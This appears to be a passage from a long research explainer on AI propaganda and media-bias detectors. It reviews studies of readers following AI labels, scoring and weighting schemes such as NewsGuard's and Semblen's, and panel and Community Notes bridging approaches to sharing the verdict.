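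Readers whose politics matched the article's saw more bias in it after reading the model's explanation, but not after reading the experts'. This is surprising because partisans usually overlook bias on their own side. The effect could be helpful if the article really is slanted, but it also means that a false flag may sway even a newspaper's loyal readers.

### Following a model on left and right

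In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) looked at political judgements directly. They gave 124 Americans short extracts from three articles about the same event, one each from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing outlet, without naming the outlets. Participants labelled each extract left, centre or right and rated their confidence. They then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or three bullet points, and answered again.

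Participants changed 51 of their 372 judgements, or 14%. This rate is low partly because they had already agreed with the model in most cases. In the 144 cases where they had disagreed, they switched to its label 42 times, or 29%. The length of the explanation made a large difference. Participants switched in 42% of these cases after reading the bullet points and in 15% after reading the single sentence.

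GPT-4o's labels matched the outlets' AllSides ratings only about half the time. The share of participants who agreed with the rating rose from 68% to 76% when the label matched it and fell from 26% to 18% when it didn't. Overall, participants agreed with the ratings 47% of the time both before and after seeing the labels. Their confidence still rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the label matched.

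An outlet's rating isn't always the right label for a few lines from one of its articles, so some of the model's "wrong" labels may be defensible. Two trained researchers who labelled the same extracts matched the ratings 90% and 82% of the time, which suggests that most of the model's mismatches were real mistakes. The study also had no group that simply read the extracts twice, and a second reading might have raised confidence by itself.

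Participants also agreed with each other more after seeing the model's labels. Agreement will also rise when people all follow the same slanted tool, so a newsroom or classroom could wrongly take it as a sign that the tool is helping people find the right answer.

### Could a slanted tool change political opinions?

Believing a flag on an article is different from changing one's mind about taxes or immigration. AI models can change people's political views when used to persuade. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

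Covert persuasion may be weaker. Suppose a chatbot argued against its users' views on a carbon tax whenever the tax came up, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. Many users would rarely mention the tax, so they would see few of its arguments.

A hidden slant in an everyday tool might therefore change few users' opinions. A detector that is slightly stricter with articles that favour a carbon tax probably won't turn many readers against the tax, especially since it assesses only how the articles are written.

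However, a news label would be more noticeable than that chatbot's arguments. Its slant may be hidden, but readers would see its verdict, often with a reason, on every article and not only when they raise a topic. That makes a label more like open persuasion, although it can't answer a reader's objections as a chatbot can. Chen and colleagues' results therefore can't show how far a slanted detector would change readers' opinions.

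A detector is also more likely to change opinions about a newspaper than about a policy. A reader could keep her views on the carbon tax but cancel her subscription to a newspaper that shares them because the detector flagged its articles. If an advertiser drops the newspaper because of the flags, the newspaper loses revenue whether or not any reader believed them.

A detector may also be better at creating doubt than conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but didn't strengthen those beliefs, even when the researchers instructed the AI to do so. Since a detector mostly criticises, its effect might last longer than the Zurich experiment suggests, though nobody has tested this with labels.

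### Who took part, and for how long

| Study | Participants | What the AI judged | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoferer and colleagues | 506 native English speakers | Propaganda techniques | One week later |
| Spinde and colleagues | 470 in the US and UK, then 846 in the US | Biased wording | Same session |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 2,159 in the US | Truth of headlines | Same session |
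| Danry and colleagues | 589 in the US | Truth of headlines | Same session |
| Wessel and colleagues | 504 in the US | Bias in an article | Just after the explanation |
| Wang and colleagues (Delaware) | 124 in the US | Left, centre or right | Same session |

The immediate effect of AI labels is well established. Across three kinds of judgement, a minority of readers changed their view of an article or headline to match an AI verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. The size of that minority is much less certain, because it depends on the task, the explanation and how the researchers asked. The participants were Americans, most of them paid to take part in online surveys. The Delaware sample had 68 Democrats and only 21 Republicans, too few to show whether Republicans follow a model less often.

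There is little evidence on lasting effects. Only Hoferer and colleagues tested people again after the first day, and they were looking for improved critical thinking rather than damage to a newspaper's reputation. None of the six experiments followed people using a detector on the news they normally read. To test the effects of a slanted detector, researchers could give regular readers of several newspapers either a balanced detector or a version deliberately harder on one side, then ask them two months later which newspapers they still trusted.

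## Do published criteria and severity scales make the verdict fairer?

Some readers will believe a detector's labels whether they are right or wrong, so outsiders need a way to check how it produces them. A developer who wanted to make that possible would have to publish quite a lot:

| What the developer publishes | What an outsider might find | What it mainly exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of each technique | A definition that fits one side's usual arguments better | Built-in slant |
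| Labelled examples, and who labelled them | Slogans and insults taken mostly from one party | Built-in slant |
| Full instructions to the language model | An order to ignore certain sources | Deliberate control |
| Model and version | A slant that researchers have already measured in that model | Built-in slant |
| Threshold for a flag | A cut-off that catches far more of one side's newspapers | Built-in slant |
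| Error rates for each political side | More false positives on one side | Built-in slant |
| Funding | Money from a ministry, a party or a rival publisher | Deliberate control |
| Dated log of changes | A stricter threshold a month before an election | Deliberate control |
| Appeals and their outcomes | Complaints that the developer ignores, or upholds for one side only | Lost trust |

The error rates are probably the most useful item because they measure slant directly. But calculating them requires labels that both sides accept, and one figure is not enough. The developer in the two-camp example could truthfully announce that the detector wrongly flags 10% of clean articles in each camp, and leave out that 41% of its flags on camp B are wrong.

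NewsGuard discloses much of how it rates news sites. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria and the points for each. The company names the writer and editors of every rating, asks outlets for comment if they look likely to fail a criterion, and publishes their complaints. It still ended up in court over alleged bias, so disclosure doesn't guarantee trust.

### Slanted or gamed in full view

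A rule can be slanted even if the government publishes it. In the country with the dam, the detector's home page could list "attacks on public institutions in emotive language" as a criterion, and the opposition newspaper would still lose its advertisers. Publishing the criterion would help the newspaper argue its case if there were an independent court to hear it.

Rules that look neutral can also leave the contested judgements to whoever applies them. NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical and points out that there is no liberal or conservative way of posting corrections. That is convincing for corrections, but the criterion NewsGuard weights most heavily, on false content, depends on its judgement. Two people could accept that criterion's wording and still disagree about whether Newsmax meets it.

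Writers can also learn from published rules what to avoid. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, quoted NewsGuard's co-chief executive Steven Brill in an article about its own perfect score. He said the share of sites with 100 points had risen from about 15% to about one in five because so many had changed their practices "to get higher scores from us, which we love". Readers do benefit from corrections, whatever the publisher's motive. To prevent one kind of gaming, NewsGuard can fail a site on the corrections criterion if the site corrects errors only because of NewsGuard's review.

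With a propaganda detector, the changes would more often be cosmetic. A writer can run a draft through the tool and replace each marked word with a milder one without changing the argument. A state news agency has staff for this, but a volunteer newsletter probably doesn't. Keeping the criteria secret wouldn't help much, because anyone with access to the tool can find the words it marks by trial and error, and it would also hide any interference by a funder.

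### Naming the technique instead

A developer can also drop the word "propaganda" and name only the techniques. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* favours this approach because people disagree so much about where the neutral point on a left-right scale is. In a 2018 British poll it cites, 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned right and 9% thought it leaned left. Among right-wing respondents, 50% thought it leaned left and 14% thought it leaned right. The scale also varies by country. Universal healthcare is a left-wing cause in the United States, but mainstream conservative parties in many European countries support it.

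The alternative is a list of 38 types of bias, laid out like the periodic table. Each type must be recognisable from a sentence or short passage alone and able to bias a text by itself. On this account, propaganda is the intentional use of these types, but an annotator gives a sentence the same label whatever the intention behind it or the cause it serves, so even emotional appeals in polio vaccination campaigns count as bias.

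This removes the left-right direction from the label, but not all of the politics. One of the 38 types is "normalwashing", which means avoiding a harsh description that objectively applies. The example is a news report that Trump, in remarks about migrants, "invoked his long-held fascination with genes and genetics". According to the Table, a journalist who refuses to call an objectively racist statement racist is biased. But calling the statement racist means using a strongly negative word, which could count as another type, "word choice". To choose between the two, an annotator has to decide whether the remarks were racist, which Trump's supporters and opponents disagree about.

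The list also depends on the texts it was drawn from. Of the 26,464 sentences used, 16,229 came from users of BiasScanner, the researchers' own bias detector, which had already flagged them. A type of bias that BiasScanner tends to miss was therefore less likely to get onto the list. In a random sample of 155 biased sentences, 58% had biased word choice, so even if a detector used the whole list, many of its flags would still be for strong wording.

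Software can also name the wrong technique. Before compiling the Table, Menzner and Leidner tested several OpenAI models on an earlier list of 27 types (*Improved Models for Media Bias Detection and Subcategorization*, 2024). On 133 biased sentences they had labelled by hand, the best model, a version of GPT-4, named the right type 45% of the time, compared with under 5% for random guessing. Current models would presumably do better, but mistakes matter more when readers are given only the technique's name.

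### Would readers still see a verdict?

Semblen, a website and browser extension, names techniques instead of calling articles propaganda. Semblen's *The news, analyzed* (2026) lists 15 articles a day from a fixed set of outlets, with the techniques in each and the percentage of sentences flagged. A note says this is "not a judgment of whether it's true". Semblen's *Today's news, analyzed* (2026) describes the selection as politically balanced.

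On 20 November 2026, the two articles at the top of Semblen's list were attacks on Elon Musk from left-wing outlets, *Mother Jones* (64.7% of sentences flagged) and the *Intercept* (51.8%). A week later, the top two were immigration stories from the right-wing site Breitbart (55.6% and 37.0%). Two days are far too few to show whether Semblen is biased, but someone who saw only one of these lists could easily conclude that it was biased against the left or the right, depending on the list.

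The note about truth probably won't stop readers from taking a flag as a verdict, because they can still take it as a verdict on the writer's fairness. Semblen listed "scapegoating" among the techniques in one of the Breitbart stories, about a man living in the country illegally who won $1 million in a lottery. That label implies that the writer blamed people unfairly. The page also lists the articles with the highest percentages first, so it looks like a ranking from worst to best.

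Semblen's wording also changed during that week. The page for 20 November listed the techniques "our model found", while the page for 27 November listed those "we found", which makes it less clear to readers that AI made the judgement. The earlier page had a menu link called "Techniques", but the later page's link to the list of techniques was called "Media bias", which sounds much more like a verdict. A log of changes should include even small edits like these. Semblen already does something similar for outlets by marking articles they have updated since the analysis.

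Some evidence suggests that readers respond more to a warning than to the reason for it. *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels* (2024) reports an experiment in which people saw false social media posts with either a generic automated warning or one that gave a reason. They were willing to share 2.5% of the posts with the generic warning. For two of the labels that gave reasons, the figures were 4.3% and 4.5%, but these differences could be due to chance. For a label about how the post had spread, the figure was 7.5%, which was significantly higher. The posts were false rather than propagandistic, and other experiments have found that explanations make a verdict more persuasive. Still, a developer can't assume that readers will treat a named technique as a neutral description.

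### What severity scores measure

Under a yes-or-no label, an article with one loaded sentence gets the same verdict as a page of abuse. A severity score should differ between the two, but some of these scores don't measure severity.

Proppy's propaganda index measures the classifier's confidence, as Propasafe-Hybrid's colours do. The program multiplies each feature of an article, such as the frequency of a certain word, by a weight learned in training. It adds up the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a number between 0 and 1:

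propaganda index = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, the index is 0.5, and if z is 3, it is 0.95. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues sort the articles into five bins by their index and count the top two bins as propagandistic. A high index means the article closely resembles the propaganda in the training data, even if the article is mild.

Menzner and Leidner tried to measure severity by having models rate the strength of the bias in each sentence from 0 to 1. They gave the models two examples of each type of bias. For suggestive questions, they scored "Does their community improvement plan also serve a political purpose for his campaign?" at 0.6 and a version that called the plan a ploy to fool voters at 0.9. Many editors would want a reporter to ask the milder question, so the examples reflect a view of what journalists should do. The models' ratings differed from the researchers' own by 0.22 to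 0.26 on average, not much better than the 0.31 for random numbers. The study didn't compare the errors on left-wing and right-wing sentences.

NewsGuard's score measures an outlet's practices. The score is the sum of the points for each criterion that the site passes:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
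| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact details or biographies | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none. It admits that this can make scores less precise, but considers partial points unworkable for people rating thousands of sites. A site also gets full points for a criterion that doesn't apply to it, such as labelling adverts when it has none.

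The weights have political consequences. Suppose a dissident newsletter publishes nothing false, but hides its owner, editor and writers for their safety, mixes news with opinion and has never printed a correction. It would lose 42.5 points and score 57.5, which NewsGuard describes as "unreliable". A site that failed only the two heaviest criteria, on false content and irresponsible reporting, would score 60 and count as "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably fail on corrections too. NewsGuard acknowledges part of the problem, saying that highly professional sites in dangerous places may get 95 instead of 100 because they can't name their journalists.

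Other weights would be just as defensible. NewsGuard's *Rating Process and Criteria* uses a ten-point scale for television, with two points for presenting alternative viewpoints. Its website ratings have no separate criterion for this.

The simplest kind of score is the share of sentences flagged. *A Bias Aware News Recommendation System* (2018) describes a browser extension that uses this formula:

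bias score = sentences containing a listed word / all sentences

The listed words come from research on language that breaks Wikipedia's rule of neutrality, and a sentence counts as biased if it contains even one of them. Semblen also reports a share of sentences, but uses a model to find propaganda techniques. On 2 December, it flagged 11.1% of the sentences in an obituary of the investor Warren Buffett, for "glittering generalities". The obituary ranked above a *Daily Beast* story with "Sex-Mad CEO" in its headline, which had 9.5%. These percentages would match one flagged sentence in nine and two in 21, so the obituary may have ranked higher just because it was shorter.

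### Two articles and two rankings

Suppose a detector flags sentences in two articles of 40 sentences each, and finds one technique in each flagged sentence.

| | First article | Second article |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 6 | 11 |
| Name calling | 2 | 0 |
| Appeal to fear | 1 | 0 |
| Score with equal weights | 9/40 = 22.5% | 11/40 = 27.5% |
| Score if an appeal to fear counts five times | 13/40 = 32.5% | 11/40 = 27.5% |

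With equal weights, the second article looks worse. If the developer decides that an appeal to fear is as bad as five loaded sentences, the first article's total becomes 6 + 2 + 5 = 13, and the first looks worse instead. The articles tie at a weight of three, so the ranking depends on whether the developer chooses a higher or lower weight.

The detector finds the same techniques in the same sentences every time, but the verdict depends on the cut-off as much as on the weights. With equal weights, a cut-off of 25% labels only the second article as propaganda, and a cut-off of 30% labels neither. With the heavier weight for fear, 25% labels both articles and 30% labels only the first.

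Giving every technique equal weight, as Prta does, is also a value judgement, because it treats them all as equally bad. Experiments could show which techniques change readers' beliefs most, which would be a better basis for the weights than guesswork. But somebody would still have to decide whether frightening people is worse than insulting them. Weighting fear heavily would most penalise campaigns that warn of a danger, and doing the same for name calling would most penalise writers who attack politicians personally.

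Writers can also lower a share-of-sentences score without removing any loaded words. If the second article's writer merges ten of the 11 loaded sentences into five longer ones, the article has six flagged sentences out of 35, or 17%.

### Gains, false precision and cut-offs

NewsGuard used to display a green mark for sites with at least 60 points and a red one for the rest, so a site with 65 points looked the same as one with 95. The company explained in its *Note to Users* that this "oversimplifies" and that it would show the score instead. A graded detector could likewise give an article with a few loaded sentences a low severity score and avoid the harsh label.

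Scores can also help remove doubtful flags. When Menzner and Leidner discarded flags with a low strength rating, precision rose and recall fell. They considered the gain in precision worth the loss in recall for flags rated below 0.5, but not for those rated higher.

A scale can also show uncertainty if the developer chooses to include it. A score like 27.5% looks exact, but if about a third of the flags are wrong, as in Sharma and colleagues' test of six models, then about three of the first article's nine flags and four of the second's 11 would be wrong. With equal weights, a difference of two sentences would then mean very little. To reflect this uncertainty, the display could give a range or state that the results don't show which article is worse. It could also show the number of flags for each technique, which the single score hides.

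It isn't clear whether readers judge articles better with a graded score than with a yes-or-no label. The closest experiments are about false news, and *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises several of them. In one, specific labels such as "rated false" or the milder "disputed" reduced belief in false headlines more than general warnings did. In another, labelling some false headlines made people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, but marking some verified headlines as "true" reduced this effect. None of these experiments tested propaganda labels or compared a numerical score with a yes-or-no verdict.

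The result on unlabelled headlines is a reason to give every article a score, but a score of 0% for the report on the dam might look even more like approval than no label would.

The biggest weakness of scales is that their users often want a yes-or-no answer. An advertiser, for example, has to decide whether to buy space on a site. NewsGuard assured advertisers that they could keep using the 60-point cutoff after the red and green marks were gone. An advertiser who did so would drop the dissident newsletter with 57.5 points and keep the site with 60.

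A search engine can rank articles by score without a cut-off. In *Bias-Mitigating News Search with BiasRank* (2025), Menzner and Leidner explore ways to reduce media bias when ranking news stories. If a search engine ranked the two 40-sentence articles by their share of flagged sentences, the weight it gave to an appeal to fear would determine which article more people read.

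## Can readers, rival models or opposing camps share the decision?

Publishing a detector's weights and cut-offs lets outsiders check the decision but doesn't change who makes it. Three proposals would take the decision away from a single judge. Readers could choose between detectors with different politics, a panel of models or people could vote, or a flag could appear only if opposing camps both accept it.

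### Detectors that admit a leaning

In *Biased by Design*, Zavolokina and colleagues assume that a propaganda detector built on a language model will have political biases and look for a way to use those biases. They propose letting readers choose and adapting the tool to each reader's political stance.

The proposal draws on two ideas from psychology: confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what you already believe, and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. If a conservative reader uses a detector with a declared conservative leaning and it flags an article in her own newspaper, she can't easily dismiss the flag as liberal bias, and the discomfort may make her reread the article.

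The group ran a qualitative user study and recommended that developers make readers aware of the tool's bias, offer personalisation and choice, and introduce diverse perspectives gradually. The third recommendation is probably the most important, because readers who always stay with a detector with their own political leaning may never feel any discomfort. A qualitative study can show how people think about such a tool, but not how many would ever switch to one from the opposing camp.

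People may pick a detector that flags mostly their opponents. If it catches 18 of 20 manipulative articles from the other camp but only two of 20 from the reader's own, she will conclude that the other camp's newspapers publish nine times as many.

Matching the tool to the reader could have the same result. In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues gave chatbots biographical details of German politicians and voters. The chatbots' answers tended to reinforce those people's politics, and profiles linked to the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland had a stronger influence than others. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

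Declaring a model's leaning may not protect readers much either. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) had people discuss political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Those given a partisan model were more likely to adopt its position, and recognising the bias didn't reduce the effect. Knowing more about AI helped slightly. Only about 54% of people with a biased model correctly identified the bias, so a clear label would at least inform the rest. But these models argued in conversation, which is probably more persuasive than a highlight.

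Reader choice also does nothing for a newspaper whose advertisers use a hostile detector, since the newspaper can't choose for them.

### Panels of models

A panel of models can outvote one model's mistake only if most of the others don't make it too. Suppose three models each give the wrong verdict on 20% of articles, and the majority decides. The panel would be wrong on about 10% of articles if the models' errors were independent, but still on 20% if all three erred on the same articles.

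| | Unrelated mistakes | Half of each model's mistakes shared by all three | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts that are wrong | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1.5% | 14% | 20% |

When three models vote on whether a news item is propaganda, a reader can trust a unanimous verdict if the models' mistakes are unrelated. But if the models share half of their mistakes, about one unanimous verdict in seven is wrong. Voting removes most of the mistakes that only one model makes, but none of those that all three make. If the shared mistakes mostly hurt one camp, the combined verdict will be more accurate than any single model's but no less slanted.

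Language models seem to share some political leanings, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) describes a German study that used Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that matches voters to parties, and found a consistent liberal bias on European politics across several mainstream models. Germani and Spitale's four models also shared a bias, all agreeing less with statements attributed to a person from China.

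If two models flag a passage and one doesn't, the split shows readers that the verdict depends on which model the developer picked. The passage may be borderline, the definition may be vague, or the models may differ in political bias. Displaying "two of three models flagged this" would be more honest than highlighting the passage in red.

### Panels of people

A panel of people can be deliberately balanced. In 2021 Allen and colleagues asked small groups of ordinary people, with equal numbers from left and right, to rate the accuracy of news headlines. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports that the groups' ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true or false. That is encouraging, but Allen's team could compare the ratings with fact-checkers' verdicts, and nobody has an equivalent for whether a passage is propaganda.

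An average can also hide a political dispute. Suppose six people from each of two camps judge two passages. All six from camp A flag the first passage and nobody from camp B does, while three from each camp flag the second. Both passages get six votes out of 12, but the first divides the camps and the second is just hard to judge. Showing the votes by camp would reveal the difference.

Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, is the largest test of a politically mixed crowd. When it began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a note appeared if at least 84% of its ratings from other contributors were "helpful", so a camp with enough raters could publish whatever it liked. On 28 February 2022 the company, then called Twitter, replaced this supermajority rule with the present one, known as bridging, which requires agreement between contributors who usually disagree.

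### The Community Notes algorithm

The algorithm doesn't ask raters about their politics. It starts with a table of who rated which notes, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce the table using this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall average, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
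- i_u is the rater's intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- i_n is the note's intercept, the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a position on a single line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

In practice, the line corresponds closely to left and right, although the algorithm finds it only from who agrees with whom.

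The algorithm also penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the viewpoints, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. In the original version, a note appeared if its intercept was at least 0.40 and counted as "not helpful" if it was −0.08 or below. Notes between those thresholds needed more ratings. The algorithm then ran again without raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. X has since added further checks.

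Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are from camp A, with a viewpoint of +1, and ten are from camp B, with a viewpoint of −1. The overall average is 0.3 and nobody is unusually lenient. We ignore the penalties, which hardly matter with this many ratings.

| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from camp A | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| "Helpful" ratings from camp B | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
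| All "helpful" ratings | 91% | 79% |
| Old rule (84%) | Shown | Not shown |
| Note's intercept | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Bridging rule (0.40) | Not shown | Shown |

For the first note, the formula has to give 1.0 for camp A and 0.1 for camp B:

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1.0

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0.1

Adding the two lines gives 0.6 + 2i_n = 1.1, so the intercept is 0.25 and the viewpoint is 0.45. The algorithm attributes much of the note's popularity to camp A liking its politics. For the second note, the two ratings are 0.8 and 0.7, so the intercept is 0.45 and the viewpoint is only 0.05. Camp A has nine times as many raters, but it still needs some support from camp B to get a note published.

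A propaganda detector could treat its flags as notes and show only those that readers from opposing camps find helpful. Unlike highlights, notes can also add a missing fact. Under the state news agency's report on the dam, a reader could write that soldiers had driven 2,000 villagers from the valley. The note would appear only if enough of the government's supporters also found it helpful.

### What changed after the switch

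Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. In a later survey, the reduction in agreement was 26% and didn't differ significantly between the parties.

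This is the best evidence so far that a way of choosing corrections can appeal to both sides. It comes from the company that built the system, and it concerns false claims rather than propaganda techniques.

In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch to bridging. Contributors' ratings became less divided into two opposing blocs, even among people who were active in both periods. However, the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, so they criticised each other more, but less along political lines. Bridging also settled fewer notes than the old rule would have. Ten independent evaluators gave higher marks to notes written after the switch, but the difference could be due to chance. Twitter changed in other ways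 during those months, so Bertani and colleagues don't claim that the algorithm caused all of these changes.

Outsiders can check for hidden interference because X publishes the algorithm and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. No propaganda detector described so far allows as thorough a check.

### AI writes, people rate

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed that both language models and people should write notes, but only people should rate them. X accepted the first AI writer that September. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86% by September 2026.

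Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which runs X and makes Grok. Their AI writer, built on Grok, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those shown. On 42% of the posts with a published note, no person had proposed a note.

The most independent test is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). From November 2025 to January 2026, their own AI writer wrote 1,614 notes on X posts, which they compared with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the AI notes more helpful on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Raters also tended to find the AI notes more neutral in language and better sourced. But only 13% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones, partly because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes often arrived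 later and collected fewer ratings.

People therefore still decide which notes appear, but they can't approve a note that nobody has written. SpaceXAI's writer uses one model to predict which posts are likely to end up with a published note, and skips most of the others in its largest feed. Other models then reject weak drafts, including a version of Grok that judges each draft five times. Asking the same model five times mostly removes random variation and leaves any slant in place, even though it resembles a panel. If Grok were less likely to flag problems in posts from one party, fewer of those posts would get notes, and the raters would have no way to correct that.

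There are some safeguards. SpaceXAI has published the writer's code and instructions, and the writer has to use the same interface and quotas as outside developers. A newspaper or party that thought Grok was ignoring certain posts could run its own writer. In June, 19 accounts run by SpaceXAI or outside developers were still active.

### Late, rare and silent

Bertani and colleagues cite research that found notes appeared on average 26 hours after the post, while a post gets half of its reposts in about six hours. Only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever showed one. AI writers have probably shortened the delay since then. X also began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after criticism that notes were too slow, according to a comment published by Meta's Oversight Board (2025). But faster writing doesn't help if the raters can't agree. *Threats to the sustainability of Community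 Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly fallen since May 2024.

Bridging is weakest on the subjects that divide people most. The paper *Community Notes* (2025) cites a 2024 report in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate judged that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. The Center is a campaign group and a critic of X, but the result is to be expected, because the algorithm treats an accurate note that one camp rejects much like a partisan note.

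In the example of the 40 correct flags, readers in each camp accepted only eight of the 20 flags on their own side's articles. A propaganda detector that used a bridging rule would therefore keep at most 16 of the 40. Hardly anyone would complain about those 16, but at least 24 manipulative articles would go unflagged.

Raters may divide over more than left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) ran a version of the algorithm on 212.9 million ratings, allowing each rater two viewpoints instead of one. They found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of the left-right one, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most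 along it.

Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But the pattern suggests that a flag on an anti-vaccine article could fail even if the left and right both supported it, because people who distrust health agencies would reject it. Andreou and Sirivianos want the algorithm to represent more than one kind of disagreement, but they leave open whether such notes should appear.

They also cite a simulation in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. Approval from "both camps" would mean very little in a country where the government can pay people to rate notes or arrest them for rating the wrong way. Meta's *Community Notes* also requires agreement between people who have disagreed before, so it probably shares many of these weaknesses.

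### Notes and highlights on every page

In December 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Design Sketches*, which proposes extending these ideas to the whole internet. Two of its five sketches describe tools close to a propaganda detector.

"Community notes for everything" would show a small card next to a questionable claim on any website. AI would write the card, and a classifier would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find it helpful, so the card could appear before anyone had rated it. Readers' actual reactions would serve as a check. Forethought estimates that this would cost one to ten cents for a tweet-length text, which is cheap if thousands of people read it.

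Using a classifier to predict whether both camps will agree would remove most of the delay, but the classifier would decide until the ratings came in. A prediction of agreement is also weaker than actual agreement. The simulated Republicans in Feroz and Kunst's study show how wrong such predictions can be, though a classifier trained on millions of real ratings should do better.

"Rhetoric highlighting" would mark loaded language, insinuation, selective quotation and misrepresented sources as people read. The software would identify the claims in a text, look up the works the text cites, run classifiers for each kind of problem, and decide which problems are serious and clear enough to show. Readers could hide whole categories of flag, and writers could run the tool on their own drafts. Checking the cited works would catch some problems that most technique detectors miss, but flags for loaded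 language would still miss slanted framing.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Forethought assumes that someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each, and that the software makes five calls to a language model per sentence at 1,000 tokens each. An hour of reading would therefore use 3 million tokens, which at the time cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds.

Forethought says little about political bias in these two tools, but it asks how people could learn to trust good versions and not distorted ones. It answers this most fully for a third tool it sketches, which would rate public figures on their past statements. It expects unreliable people to attack the ratings and perhaps build rival tools, and thinks a method that outsiders can audit is probably essential. On controversial subjects, it suggests letting users name the sources they trust, or marking the subject as controversial.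 NewsGuard's experience suggests that an open method won't stop the attacks. Letting users name their sources would again let people choose a judge who agrees with them.

When Forethought posted the sketches on a forum in February 2026 (*Some tools for collective epistemics*), commenters were more worried about whether anyone would use the tools. One, mako yass, objected that browser extensions are almost never widely adopted and that unmoderated annotations would be annoying to read. mako yass preferred to show people mainly highlights from others in their own network, which could easily leave them hearing only from their own side. Another commenter suggested building the tools into AI assistants, and a third, already working on a browser extension, proposed starting with one community and a few popular pages.

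### Which problem does each one solve?

| | Built-in slant | Deliberate control | Lost trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader choice | Declares the slant but doesn't remove it | Readers can leave a detector they suspect, if the alternatives are independent | Readers may trust their own detector more and the other side's less |
| Panel of models | Cancels slants that differ and keeps those the models share | Harder to rig if rival companies make the models | Nobody has tested this on propaganda |
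| Balanced panel of people | Cancels partisanship if both halves are about equally partisan | Depends on who recruits the panel | A split vote may look like a political quarrel |
| Bridging | Blocks most one-sided flags but can leave one side's propaganda unmarked | Outsiders can rerun a published algorithm, but organised raters can still distort the result | Both parties found the chosen notes more helpful |

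Bridging has the strongest evidence behind it, and its main fault is that it can fail to reach a verdict. That makes it best suited to decisions where a false accusation does more harm than missed propaganda, such as whether a platform should hide an article. It would work poorly for warning readers about propaganda during an election campaign, when the camps agree least and a day's delay matters most.

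A panel of models is quicker and could cover every article, so it better suits a tool that only advises readers. It would work best with models from companies in different countries and a display of how each one voted. Reader choice is the hardest option to recommend alone, since each camp could end up with its own detector and list of the other side's propaganda. It might be more useful if the tool always showed a second verdict from a detector with the opposite leaning, which would also fit the Zurich group's advice to introduce other perspectives gradually.
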